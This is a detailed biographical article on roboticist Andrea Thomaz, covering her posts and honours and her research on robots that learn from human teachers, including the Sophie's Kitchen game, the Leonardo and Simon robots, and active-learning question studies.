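# Andrea Thomaz: a career in robots that learn from people, from the MIT Media Lab to Diligent Robotics

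## Her posts, degrees and honours

Andrea Thomaz is an American roboticist who works in human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots communicate and work together, and how to design robots for this. Most of her research is about how a machine can learn new tasks from people who cannot program it. She began this work as a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and continued it as a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Texas (UT) at Austin. She then co-founded Diligent Robotics, whose wheeled, one-armed robot Moxi carries supplies, samples and medicines in hospitals. She is the company's chief executive and kept that job after Serve Robotics, a maker of sidewalk delivery robots, bought the company in January 2026.

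Most of the dates below come from Texas ECE, the electrical and computer engineering department at UT Austin. Some of Thomaz's titles come from other sources because short biographies often get her ranks wrong.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1999 | B.S. in electrical and computer engineering, UT Austin |
| 2002 | Master of science, MIT |
| 2006 | Ph.D. in Media Arts and Sciences, MIT |
| 2007 | Assistant professor, School of Interactive Computing, Georgia Tech |
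| Between September 2012 and September 2013 | Associate professor, Georgia Tech |
| January 2016 | Associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, UT Austin |
| 2016 | First federal grant to Diligent Robotics, with Thomaz as co-founder and chief executive |
| By 2025 | No longer a professor at UT Austin; her titles there are now adjunct faculty member and senior research scientist |
| January 2026 | Sale of Diligent Robotics to Serve Robotics; Thomaz continues to lead it |

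### Degrees and university posts

Thomaz told The Daily Texan, UT's student newspaper, that her interest in the field began with a class in artificial intelligence "at the very end of my time at UT", where she took her first degree. She said she liked how the field combined algorithms and speech recognition. At the MIT Media Lab, her first adviser was Ted Selker, and Cynthia Breazeal, a pioneer of robots with expressive faces and social behaviour, supervised her doctorate.

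Thomaz submitted her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), to the Program in Media Arts and Sciences in MIT's School of Architecture and Planning. Some biographies wrongly put the doctorate in electrical engineering, along with her MIT master's, and The Daily Texan wrongly put it in robotics. The thesis's title page lists the 2002 master's degree without a department. That degree probably came through the Media Lab too, since Thomaz thanks Selker in her acknowledgements for introducing her to the lab. Her two thesis readers were Andrew Barto of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (explained below), and Rosalind Picard of MIT, who is best known for her work on computers and human emotion.

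Thomaz's thesis is dated 5 May 2006. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2007), the University of New Mexico Computer Science department's notice for a talk she gave there on 15 February 2007, still lists her at MIT. She joined the Georgia Tech faculty later that year.

The most common error in accounts of her career is her rank at Georgia Tech. Texas ECE, WNCG (2016), the UT research group that she joined on her return to Austin, and ScienceWriters' *Andrea Thomaz*, a speaker biography from October 2016, all describe her as an associate professor there from 2007 to 2016. But Georgia Tech's own announcements give her rank as assistant professor, the entry rank for American faculty who hope for a permanent post, in *Technology Review Names Tech Professor Top Innovator* (2009) and again on 14 September 2012 in *Andrea Thomaz Named "Brilliant 10"* (2012). Georgia Tech (2013) called her an associate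 professor on 11 September 2013, when it announced a $426,000 federal grant for one of her projects. She was therefore promoted between those two dates, about six years after she arrived, which is the usual interval. Georgia Tech's research directory also wrongly lists her as "Professor" in the School of Interactive Computing, beside a UT e-mail address.

UT Austin hired her as an associate professor in January 2016, and she ran the Socially Intelligent Machines Lab there, as she had at Georgia Tech. Some biographies describe the post as tenured, as is usual for American associate professors, but this is less certain because neither WNCG nor ScienceWriters mentioned tenure when she arrived.

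She no longer holds the professorship. Texas Robotics, the university's robotics programme, still called her an associate professor during the Covid-19 pandemic, when she and Moxi appeared on NBC Nightly News. By 2025, *Dr. Andrea Thomaz*, a speaker biography for the SXSW festival in Austin, said she "was a Robotics Professor at UT Austin". Texas ECE now describes her as an adjunct faculty member and senior research scientist. An adjunct normally teaches or advises without a permanent faculty post, so these titles are consistent with her having left the professorship but kept a looser tie to the university. Diligent Robotics' own biography, *Andrea Thomaz*, is out of date in describing her as a current UT professor.

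For some years she did both jobs. In an undated profile, This Week Health's *Andrea Thomaz*, she wrote that she held her UT professorship and directed the lab while running Diligent. The company was already operating in 2016, the year she moved to Austin. WNCG's *Diligent Robotics Brings Socially Intelligent Robots to Healthcare Teams* dates the first phase of the company's small-business grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to that year.

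### Honours

Thomaz's four best-known honours are two research grants and two places on magazine lists. All four are reserved for people early in their careers, and she received them while she was an assistant professor.

The first came from the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, which runs a Young Investigator programme for academics who received their doctorates within the previous five years. In 2008 it funded 27 of 208 proposals, at up to $100,000 a year for three years, according to its *ONR Announces 2008 Young Investigator Award Recipients* (2008). Its *2008 Young Investigators* lists Thomaz's proposal as "Turn-taking: A Fundamental Skill for Human-robot Interaction". Turn-taking means alternating between speaking and listening in a conversation, or between acting and waiting in a shared task. Thomaz proposed to build a cognitive architecture, the software framework that connects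 what a robot perceives to what it does, that would let a robot take turns with a person. The grant would support her work and two graduate students, and pay for a new robot, according to Georgia Tech's *Interactive Computing Professor Wins Navy Research Grant* (2010).

In 2009 *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine, named her to the TR35, its yearly list of 35 innovators under 35. Expert judges and the magazine's editors chose that year's list from more than 300 nominees. In the accompanying profile, *Andrea Thomaz*, Grifantini praised the aim of having robots learn from their users, so that experts need not program every task, and the way her robots used gestures and facial expressions to show their teachers whether they had understood. Grifantini named two robots, Simon and Junior, and reported one experimental result, that Junior learned how to open and close a box from people with no training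 as teachers. Georgia Tech later wrote that the award recognised her work in robot-human interaction and the development of Simon, her best-known robot.

Thomaz received the NSF's CAREER award in 2010. It supports junior faculty who show promise as both researchers and teachers, and Georgia Tech has described it as the foundation's most prestigious award for early-career faculty. Biographies of Thomaz give the year of her award but not the project. The best indication of her work at the time is the abstract for a seminar she gave at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute while still an assistant professor. It describes robots that learn partly by questioning their teachers, and identifies two difficulties in building them, which are timing the interaction well and choosing good questions.

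The fourth honour does focus on Simon. *Popular Science* names ten scientists under 40 each year as its "Brilliant 10", and the magazine's *Brilliant 10* (2012) describes Simon moving a red block from one hand into a cup held in the other and then asking about the task. Thomaz called this "whittling away the hypothesis space", because each answer rules out some of the things the lesson might have meant. The magazine also noted that she invited people in off the street to teach the robot and adjusted its algorithms according to how they got on. Her reason also fits her later company rather well: "Everyone is different, every house is different, every office, every hospital".

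Georgia Tech has cited Thomaz as a "College of Computing Professor of Excellence". This was the 2010 Subaru Professor of Excellence award, a more modest honour than its name suggests. It was part of a partnership between the university and the car maker. According to Georgia Tech's *Andrea Thomaz* (2010), Subaru picked one professor from each college, held a lunch for them and gave the university $1,000 in Thomaz's name.

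Thomaz's company biography at Diligent Robotics lists her as a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences, without giving a year. The title comes from the Academy's Frontiers of Science symposia, where young researchers hear about work in fields far from their own. Invitations are selective, but being a Kavli Fellow is different from being elected to the Academy. According to the National Academy of Sciences, in *About Frontiers*, the programme has more than 6,900 past participants. One of them, the neuroscientist in *Singer selected as National Academy of Sciences Kavli Fellow* (Singer, 2018), attended a joint Chinese-American symposium in Nanjing.

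The other entry is recognition by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists and engineers who advise the White House. Diligent Robotics does not explain what form the recognition took. Robohub's *IROS2020 plenary and keynote talks focus series 6* used the same wording in 2020 to introduce a conference talk. In November of that year, Leffler (2020), in *A Conversation with Diligent Robotics Co-Founder Andrea Thomaz*, changed it to "serving on" the council. But the President appoints the council's members, as TV Worldwide's *About PCAST* explains, and a company listing its founder's distinctions would be unlikely to describe a presidential appointment as "recognized by". There is therefore no good reason to call her a member, though she may have addressed the council or contributed to its work in some other way.

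Her later honours reflect her work at Diligent Robotics more than her academic research. *Texas Monthly* listed her among the most powerful Texans of 2018, and she was a finalist for Ernst & Young's regional Entrepreneur of the Year award for 2024.

### The ideas behind the work

Thomaz's early research builds on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trying actions and favouring those that lead to more reward. Reward is a positive or negative number the machine receives, based on how good or bad an outcome was. The machine's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and the aim is to find a policy that leads to the most reward over time.

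Her thesis uses a common version called Q-learning. The machine treats the world as being in one of a limited number of states, and in each state it has a limited number of actions to choose from. For every pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ it stores an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will eventually follow from taking that action there. The estimates start out random or all equal. After each action the machine receives a reward $r$, finds itself in a new state $s'$, and corrects the estimate:

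$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the gap between the latest evidence of an action's value and the previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each update corrects, and the discount $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward. Suppose a robot must grip the lid of a box and then lift it. Lifting earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and nothing else earns a reward. All estimates begin at zero, with $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 0.9. The first successful lift raises the estimate for lifting to 0.5. The next time the robot grips the lid, it earns no immediate reward, but it can now take an action with an estimated value of 0.5, so the estimate for gripping rises to 0.225. In this way, value spreads backwards from the goal to the steps that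 lead to it. A simple policy is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and occasionally try another.

An engineer normally writes the reward into the program in advance, a point Thomaz stressed in her thesis. She argued that machine learning always involves a human, who chooses the training examples and their order, decides which features of the world the machine should attend to, and judges when it has learned enough. In reinforcement learning that person also defines the reward, and so defines the task. All of this takes expertise that the owner of a household robot will not have. Thomaz proposed designing the human teacher and the learning machine as one interacting system, an approach she called Socially Guided Machine Learning. Her model was the way adults teach children, in which the adult breaks a skill into manageable steps, the child shows interest or confusion,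 and the adult adjusts.

A person can also teach a robot by demonstration, either by performing the task in front of it or by moving its arm through the motions. This method, called learning from demonstration, was well established before Thomaz began. Her thesis describes a 1994 robot that watched someone assemble blocks and worked out a plan to do the same, and a later system that learned to put a peg in a hole from a person wearing a sensor glove. A demonstration shows a robot how to do a task, while a reward indicates only how well it did. In a 1997 experiment that combined the two, a robot used a human demonstration of swinging up a pendulum to work out a reward function, then learned the task by reinforcement.

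In The Daily Texan, Sonia Chernova, a roboticist who worked with Thomaz, called her "one of the pioneers" of robots learning from demonstration. Much of Thomaz's work at Georgia Tech was in this area. In 2006 she complained that designers of machines that learn from people had relied on intuition about how people teach, and had seldom tested the machines with anyone outside the laboratory.

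## Her MIT doctorate: what people mean when they reward a robot

Thomaz did her doctoral research in Cynthia Breazeal's Robotic Life Group at the Media Lab. Since 2002 the group and the film-effects company Stan Winston Studios had been developing Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face. Thomaz used Leonardo for part of her doctoral work, but most of her evidence about human teachers came from a computer game. She came to machine learning as an outsider, and in her thesis she thanked Andrew Barto, one of her two readers, for his "support of a newcomer with a different perspective".

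The thesis tests an assumption in earlier work by several researchers, who had let people train robots and game characters by controlling the reward. Their algorithms treated a person's reward like any other reward from the environment, as an evaluation of what the learner had just done. In Thomaz's terms, they assumed that people give only feedback. She suspected that people would also try to give guidance about what the learner should do or attend to next. An algorithm that treats guidance as feedback will learn the wrong thing from a well-meaning teacher. Thomaz proposed designing the teacher and the learner as one system, which she called Socially Guided Machine Learning. That work therefore had to start with how people teach when nobody has told them how the machine learns.

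### Sophie's Kitchen

In the game, Sophie's Kitchen, a simulated robot named Sophie has to learn to bake a cake. She stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. She can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. She must put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. One successful sequence in the thesis takes 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which bring a reward of −1 and restart the kitchen. Every step short of the goal also brings a reward of −0.04, to encourage short sequences. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, reports that the game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. That is very small compared with a real kitchen,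 and unlike a real robot's actions, Sophie's always have the same results.

The player cannot control Sophie directly. Dragging the mouse up sends a positive reward and dragging it down sends a negative one, on a scale from −1 to +1. A player can attach the reward to an object by clicking on it first. Thomaz recorded these object rewards to find out what players meant by them, but the algorithm ignored the object and treated them like any other reward.

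Each state includes where Sophie is facing and where each object is. She learns by the Q-learning rule given earlier, which moves the estimate for her latest action towards the reward she just received plus the discounted value of her best next action. Thomaz set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.3, so each update moves the estimate 30% of the way to that sum. Thomaz set the discount $\gamma$ to 0.75, so a reward one step away counts for three quarters as much as an immediate one.

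Suppose that all the estimates are zero, and ignore the small step cost. Sophie has just turned from the table to the shelf, where the empty bowl is. The player clicks on the bowl and sends +0.8, meaning "pick it up". The algorithm credits the reward to the turn she has already made:

$$0 + 0.3\,(0.8 + 0.75 \times 0 - 0) = 0.24$$

The estimate for picking up the bowl is still zero, so Sophie is no more likely to choose the bowl than the flour. If she now turns back to the table, she gets no reward but returns to a state where the estimate for turning to the shelf is 0.24. The estimate for turning back therefore rises to $0.3 \times 0.75 \times 0.24 = 0.054$. Her estimates now favor turning back and forth over picking up the bowl, and a player who keeps encouraging her at the shelf will make this worse.

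### What the players did

Thomaz recruited 18 people from the MIT campus for the first study. Their mean rating of their own experience with machine learning was 3.7 out of 7, which she considered above average, so they did not fully represent the ordinary people she had in mind. All but one taught Sophie to bake the cake. A software error interrupted four sessions, and Thomaz and colleagues based some of their analysis on the 13 people who finished the whole task.

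Many players used object rewards as guidance, although the written instructions called them feedback. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of these rewards were for the last object Sophie had used. Thomaz then looked for rewards that only guidance could explain, and chose those given to an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. No sensible recipe involves putting one back there empty, so such a reward is unlikely to be praise for something Sophie has done. Fifteen of the 18 players gave them. In interviews, several said they had been trying to show her what to use next. This is good evidence that people want to give guidance, but weaker evidence of how often they would mix it into a plain reward signal, because clicking on an object is much like pointing at it. Some players also said they had not understood what object rewards were for.

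The second finding was that players adjusted to the learner. The ratio of rewards to actions rose over the first three quarters of the sessions and averaged 0.77 overall. Thomaz had expected players to lose interest and send fewer rewards over time, as users of an earlier chat-room program had done. Players told her that they gave more rewards once they saw that the rewards were helping. Many said Sophie learned in stages, which is a fair description of Q-learning, since its progress often becomes visible only when the learner starts again after a failure. Players also gave up on object rewards after noticing that these had no special effect. But increasing rewards over time did not suit the algorithm, which benefits more from rewards early in training than from later ones.

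Players also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Thomaz first put this down to Sophie's improvement, but most players favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that players may have felt Sophie needed encouragement, or may have stopped sending negative rewards because she seemed to ignore them. The first study could not show which explanation was right.

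### Three changes to the learner

Thomaz then changed the game in three ways and tested each change with new players. The first change gave players a separate way to give guidance. They could right-click an object to draw a yellow square around it, and Sophie paused for 1.5 seconds before each action to give them time. If a player marked an object, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it. Rewards still updated her estimates as before. In the example above, a player could now mark the bowl, see Sophie pick it up, and then send a reward that the algorithm would credit to the right action.

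Thomaz herself first trained 20 copies of Sophie on a shortened task, ten with guidance and ten without. Guidance cut the average number of actions needed from 151.5 to 92.6. This was a best case, because she knew exactly how the algorithm worked. Guidance also made a large difference for non-expert players, as the first four rows of this table show. The remaining rows cover another change, which made Sophie undo her last action after a negative reward.

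| Change | Average per player | Without | With | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Practice rounds needed | 28.5 | 14.6 | 49% |
| Guidance | Actions needed | 816 | 368 | 55% |
| Guidance | Failed rounds | 18.9 | 11.8 | 38% |
| Guidance | Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 50% |
| Undo | Failed rounds | 6.9 | 4.4 | 37% |
| Undo | Actions before first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Undo | Actions needed | 256 | 224 | 12% |
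| Undo | Different states visited | 48 | 42 | 13% |

The undo change addressed the possibility that players thought Sophie was ignoring them. In ordinary Q-learning, a negative reward lowers an estimate but has no visible effect until the learner returns to the same state. With the change, a reward below −0.25 made Sophie reverse her last action if she could. She would put down something she had just picked up, for example, but could not take the eggs back out of the bowl. Thomaz tested this online with 97 people. Sophie failed much less often, though the 12% fall in total actions was not statistically significant. The results show that undoing helps the learner, but they do not settle why people prefer praise. *Designing an Algorithm to Learn from Real-Time Human Interaction* also describes a separate channel for encouragement, which Thomaz and Breazeal had added to see whether players wanted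 one. Sophie's algorithm treated its messages as ordinary rewards.

The third change added transparency, behaviour that shows a teacher what the learner knows, doubts or is about to do. When Sophie rated several actions about equally highly, she looked at the object of each for one second before acting, so a long series of looks meant she was undecided. Thomaz compared online players who saw this behaviour with players who had only the guidance channel, to test whether the first group gave more guidance when Sophie needed it.

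Sophie's gaze did shift players' guidance toward moments when she had more options, but the way Thomaz reported the result makes the size of the effect hard to see. She counted three or fewer options as low uncertainty and three or more as high, so cases with exactly three options appear in both groups. By her figures, gaze raised the share of guidance given under high uncertainty from 36% to 48% and lowered the share given under low uncertainty from 85% to 79%. Without the overlap, the share given when Sophie had four or five options rose from 15% to 21%, and the share given when she had one or two fell from 64% to 52%. Gaze also made Sophie wait longer when she had more options, while players who didn't see her gaze always had the same amount of time. Some of the extra guidance may have come from the longer pause rather than from her gaze.

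Thomaz used one-tailed tests for all three changes. These test for an effect only in the predicted direction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach. The main results for guidance and undoing would still be significant in two-tailed tests. But the increase in guidance under high uncertainty had a one-tailed p-value of 0.027, and would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-tailed test.

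### Leonardo

Sophie learned mostly by exploring, but Thomaz also programmed Leonardo to learn mainly through guidance, in a spoken lesson. In one example, a teacher wanted it to learn "turn the buttons on". The green button was already lit, so the teacher told Leonardo to press the other one, which was red. Four interpretations of the goal fitted this lesson, and Leonardo adopted the most specific. The teacher then started again with both buttons off, which ruled out that interpretation. The most specific one left was to turn on any button. If Leonardo tried a task and the teacher said "not quite", it waited for the teacher to lead it through the rest. Unlike Sophie, it carried on from its mistake instead of undoing it.

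A later version of Leonardo combined guidance with exploration. It tried actions by itself when nothing new was happening, practised what it had learned, and accepted suggestions such as "try to flip the box". In one session it learned to open two boxes, one by sliding and the other by pressing. These examples show that the programs worked, but not how well untrained people could teach with them.

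Thomaz tested Leonardo's body language on 21 people who had never used the robot. They had to teach it the names of three coloured buttons, check that it knew the names, and get it to turn all the buttons on. For one group, Leonardo looked where they pointed, shrugged when confused and looked back at them when it had finished. For the other, it stared straight ahead except when about to press or point to a button, and showed what it knew only when asked. Thomaz excluded three sessions, two because the robot malfunctioned and one because the participant spent a long time playing with it, which left nine people in each group.

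The group that saw the body language finished in 105 seconds on average, against 176 for the other group, but this difference was not quite significant. The clearest benefit was in catching errors. When Leonardo's gaze stayed on the red button after someone had pointed to the blue one, people noticed and taught it "red" first. To check its knowledge, people in the body-language group asked it to point to a button only 1.4 times on average, against 6.9 times in the other group. In sessions with at least two errors, the average times were 112 and 293 seconds, but the reported averages imply that only about six people in one group and four in the other had such sessions. In sessions with one error or none, the group without body language was slightly faster, at 82 seconds against 90.

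### Later work on human feedback

Other researchers took up both the game and the guidance method. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) listed Sophie's Kitchen among the field's most common testbeds and credited one of the papers based on it with formally introducing the term "interactive reinforcement learning". They classed Thomaz's yellow square as a way of guiding exploration. They also cited later work that used a similar method with a Nao robot as evidence that guiding exploration is the most natural way for people to help a reinforcement learner and needs the least data.

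The most important revision came from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Thomaz had shown that a reward may be about the future, and this paper showed that even a reward about the past depends on the learner's current policy. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route, and people judged it by whether the dog had improved. On a scale from −50 to +50, the first step of that route earned an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

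MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed treating feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of following the policy from state $s$ onwards. If an action is worth 5 and the learner's usual behaviour is worth 2, the action has an advantage of 3 and deserves praise. If the usual behaviour is worth 8, the advantage is −3 and the same action deserves criticism. Their algorithm, COACH, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. They used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, though the teacher was one of the researchers and not the kind of novice Thomaz cared about. They also objected to policy shaping, which Thomaz later helped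 to develop at Georgia Tech, because it too assumes that feedback does not depend on the learner's current behaviour.

This result supports Thomaz's finding that teachers adjust to the learner, but average feedback was negative in two of the three groups, so the preference for praise she observed is not universal. Sophie's players may have been generous early on partly because they expected little of her. MacGlashan and colleagues also cited studies in which people gave less feedback as training went on, while Thomaz's players gave more. The two patterns may be compatible, since praise should fade once a learner has mastered a task, and Thomaz's players could stop as soon as they thought Sophie could bake the cake.

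The mismatch that Thomaz identified was still a research problem in 2025, when *Training People to Reward Robots* described the opposite solution of teaching people to give the rewards an algorithm is designed for. In its exercises, people rate a robot's movements towards a target and compare their ratings with the ideal reward. One lesson is that the direction of movement does not affect the reward, which the paper describes as counterintuitive. This training may suit people who will use one robot for a long time, but it is a poor fit for the untrained users whom Thomaz wanted robots to learn from.

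In August 2026, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, in *Teaching is a Process*, questioned what experiments with a live learner can show about how people naturally teach. They argued that people change their teaching to make up for a flawed learner's faults, so they instead showed 34 people recordings of two robots learning and asked how they would help. The answers included feedback on past or expected behaviour, corrections, demonstrations, facts about the task, and deliberately leaving the robot alone. The researchers' criticism applies to Thomaz's rising rate of rewards, which she explained as adaptation to Sophie. It applies less to guidance, because players tried object rewards early and dropped them when they seemed not to work. However, people in the 2026 study only described what they would do, unlike Thomaz's players, who had to teach.

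*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026), published the same month, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and adds a caution about transparency. In some of these studies the robot was not learning at all, but its scripted gaze and responses convinced people that it was, so they put effort into teaching it for nothing. Sophie's gaze avoided this problem because it came directly from her estimates. Leonardo's body language was more mixed. Its gaze showed which button it had registered, but Thomaz also gave it blinks and idle movements just to make it seem alive.

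## Georgia Tech and UT Austin: robots that ask questions and doubt their teachers

At MIT, Thomaz had found that people who train a machine try to tell it both how well it has done and what to do next. At Georgia Tech she directed the Socially Intelligent Machines Lab, where her students measured how good untrained teachers are, built robots that ask those teachers questions, and worked out how far a robot should trust the answers.

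### The lab and its robots

In Popular Science's *Meet A Woman Who Trains Robots For A Living*, a November 2014 interview, Thomaz said users should be able to teach personal robots because the robots will work among people and "it's going to be really hard for engineers to think of" everything their owners will want. She also discussed the film *Robot & Frank*, in which an elderly man trains his robot carer to steal jewellery. Thomaz called this "kind of terrible", but said the film matched her vision for the lab because the owner could decide what he wanted the robot to do and train it to do that. She did not say what should stop an owner from teaching a robot something harmful. The experiments below test how well robots learn and do not address that problem.

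The lab's main robot, Simon, had a head, a torso, two arms and two hands. Thomaz's group designed it to work face to face with a person across a table. It had movable ears with coloured lights that blinked when it was ready for the next example. Thomaz told The Daily Texan in 2015 that Simon was "meant to be an accessible service robot", and that she hoped businesses and homes would soon have robots of this kind.

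Curi, a later robot that also had light-up ears, learned kitchen work. To teach it to serve pasta, a person dragged its arm through the scooping motion and then asked it to show what it had learned. Curi would try the task, or ask whether the position of its hand mattered at that point. Thomaz said people usually wished they could watch the robot try and then tell it "good job", and that some algorithms could use such comments.

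Maya Cakmak, one of Thomaz's doctoral students, led much of the research on teaching and questions, and completed her thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, in 2012. Crystal Chao worked on dialogue between people and robots, and Baris Akgun on learning from demonstration. CBS showed both thesis projects on national television in December 2014, according to the Socially Intelligent Machines Lab's *Demos and Events*. Vivian Chu, who later co-founded Diligent Robotics with Thomaz, was a first-year doctoral student in March 2014. She studied how robots can learn to handle objects using both sight and touch, through exploration and human guidance.

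### How well untrained people teach

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz compared ordinary people with a theoretically perfect teacher. Simon had to learn a rule about pairs of paper shapes. The 24 pieces came in four colours, three shapes and two sizes, and the teacher placed one above another in front of the robot. A pair was a "house" if the top piece was a pink triangle and the bottom piece was a square. The sizes and the colour of the bottom piece did not matter. The teacher could tell Simon whether a pair was a house, or test Simon by asking.

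Simon kept track of every rule that fitted the examples. After one house, each of the pair's six features might or might not matter, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ possible rules. A perfect teacher then shows a second house in which all three irrelevant features have changed. Only the three unchanged features are still in doubt, so $2^3 = 8$ rules remain. The teacher then shows three pairs that are not houses, each of which differs from a house in one feature that matters. Each pair halves the number of rules, from eight to four, two and one. If $r$ of $n$ features matter, the smallest number of examples that is always enough is $\min(r+2,\ n+1)$, which here is five.

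In the first experiment, 24 people taught the real Simon without advice. In the second, 20 people taught a simulated Simon on a screen, again without advice at first. Before they taught it a second concept, "ice cream", Cakmak and Thomaz asked ten of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the perfect strategy to the other ten.

| | Real robot, no advice | Simulated robot, no advice | Asked to be brief | Told the strategy | Perfect teacher |
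|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon classified every pair correctly | 14 of 24 | 18 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Yes |
| Only the correct rule remained | 6 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Yes |
| Average examples and tests before Simon classified every pair correctly | 10.9 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2 |

The first two rows differ because Simon answered by majority vote among the remaining rules, so it could get every pair right before settling on one rule. The averages in the last row cover only the lessons in which Simon settled on one rule.

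People were better at choosing examples of a house than counterexamples. Of the 24 who taught the real robot, 22 began with a house, but only two changed all the irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as they could have been. Asking people to be brief did little to improve their choice of examples, and some stopped too early. Explaining the strategy helped much more. Seven of the ten who heard it carried out its first part. They took longer over each step, but the expected time to teach Simon to classify every pair fell from 86 seconds to 56.

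But only one of the ten completed the lesson in five examples. The others usually knew that a counterexample should differ from a real example in just one feature, but they would change the same feature twice. Someone might show a pink triangle where the rule required a yellow one, and then a green triangle, which taught Simon nothing new. Comparing the two groups of ten is fairer than comparing them with the earlier lessons, because everyone had some practice by the second concept.

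### How much a robot should ask, and what

In *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots*, Thomaz and Cakmak compared learning alone with learning from people on two robots. Nine people helped one of them, Thomaz's MIT robot Leonardo, explore a puzzle box. With their help, it took an average of 3.6 actions to reach one of the goals the researchers had set, compared with 11.2 alone. Their help also made it better at opening the box from new starting positions. But Leonardo learned a wider range of tasks alone, an average of 10.4 compared with 7.6 with help. None of the nine people tried to teach it the hardest goal, making the box play a song.

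The second robot, Junior, was about ten inches high and learned what happened when it poked or grasped five objects. The researchers compared 756 systematic trials, in which they moved each object a quarter of an inch at a time, with lessons from 14 people who placed the objects wherever they liked. The lessons were better for learning about rare events. For example, Junior could open one box only from certain positions, and people tried many small variations around those positions and few elsewhere. But 29% of the people never noticed that a poke could tip some objects over, so they gave no examples of it. Thomaz and Cakmak concluded that a robot needs both systematic exploration and lessons from people.

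In active learning, a robot chooses what to ask its teacher and can request examples the teacher has left out. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had Simon ask with gestures, and argued that its questions would also show the teacher where it was unsure. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) is the main study of how often a robot should ask. In it, 24 people each taught Simon four concepts made from the same paper shapes. Simon asked nothing in one lesson and asked a question after every example in another. In a third, it asked only when the teacher's last example had taught it nothing, or when at least four fifths of the possible pairs would teach it nothing. In the fourth, it waited for the teacher to say, "do you have any questions?"

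Simon chose each question by looking for the pair that split its remaining rules most evenly. If the pair was a house under half the rules and not under the other half, either answer would eliminate half of them. Simon then asked the teacher to swap one of the pieces on the table, for example to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle.

Questions made Simon's learning faster and more accurate, but the study found no significant difference between the three ways of asking. When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the exact concept. That matches the result for the real robot in the table above, and the two papers probably report the same sessions. Everyone taught Simon without questions first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

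The three ways of asking differed more clearly in what the teachers thought of them. One person found constant questions "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt sidelined. Asked to choose between the third and fourth lessons, two thirds preferred the one in which they invited the questions. Yet teachers answered the largest share of questions when Simon asked all the time. Cakmak and colleagues suggested two reasons. Teachers who had been in charge from the start may have been reluctant to give up control, and Simon asked more useless questions in the other two lessons. It could swap only one piece at a time, so it sometimes needed an uninformative step to reach a useful pair, and people often noticed and ignored the request.

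Simon's questions did not save time. In the silent lesson, people overestimated how much Simon knew, which could lead them to stop too soon. When it asked questions, they underestimated its knowledge and kept teaching after it had learned the concept. A question showed them that Simon was unsure about something, but they had no equally clear sign that it had finished learning.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, turned to what a robot should ask when it is learning a movement. They distinguished three kinds of question:

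- A label question asks whether an attempt is correct, as in "Can I pour cereal like this?"
- A demonstration question asks the teacher to show the task again from a new starting point.
- A feature question asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the robot can pour from different heights.

They first studied what people ask. Twelve people watched videos of four unfamiliar tasks and had to ask at least three questions about each task before trying it. The participants asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature questions, 14% label questions and 4% demonstration questions. Many held up an object or acted out a movement as they asked. A robot can do the same instead of describing the angle of its wrist in words.

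Simon then asked two questions of each kind to 18 people who had taught it to pour cereal, add salt and pour a drink. Thirteen of them thought the feature questions were the smartest, and 11 thought the demonstration questions were the least smart. Label questions took about 3 seconds to answer, feature questions 7 and demonstration questions 24. But five people had trouble understanding at least one feature question, and without those cases feature questions took about 4 seconds on average.

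This is good evidence of what people think of a robot's questions, but it does not show which kind helps a robot learn most. The researchers wrote the questions in advance and used a different task for each kind, and Simon did not use the answers to learn. A robot may learn things from label questions that it would not learn from demonstrations. One of Simon's attempts was a valid way of pouring cereal that no one had demonstrated, probably because it was hard to move the robot's arm into that position.

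### Feedback that may be wrong

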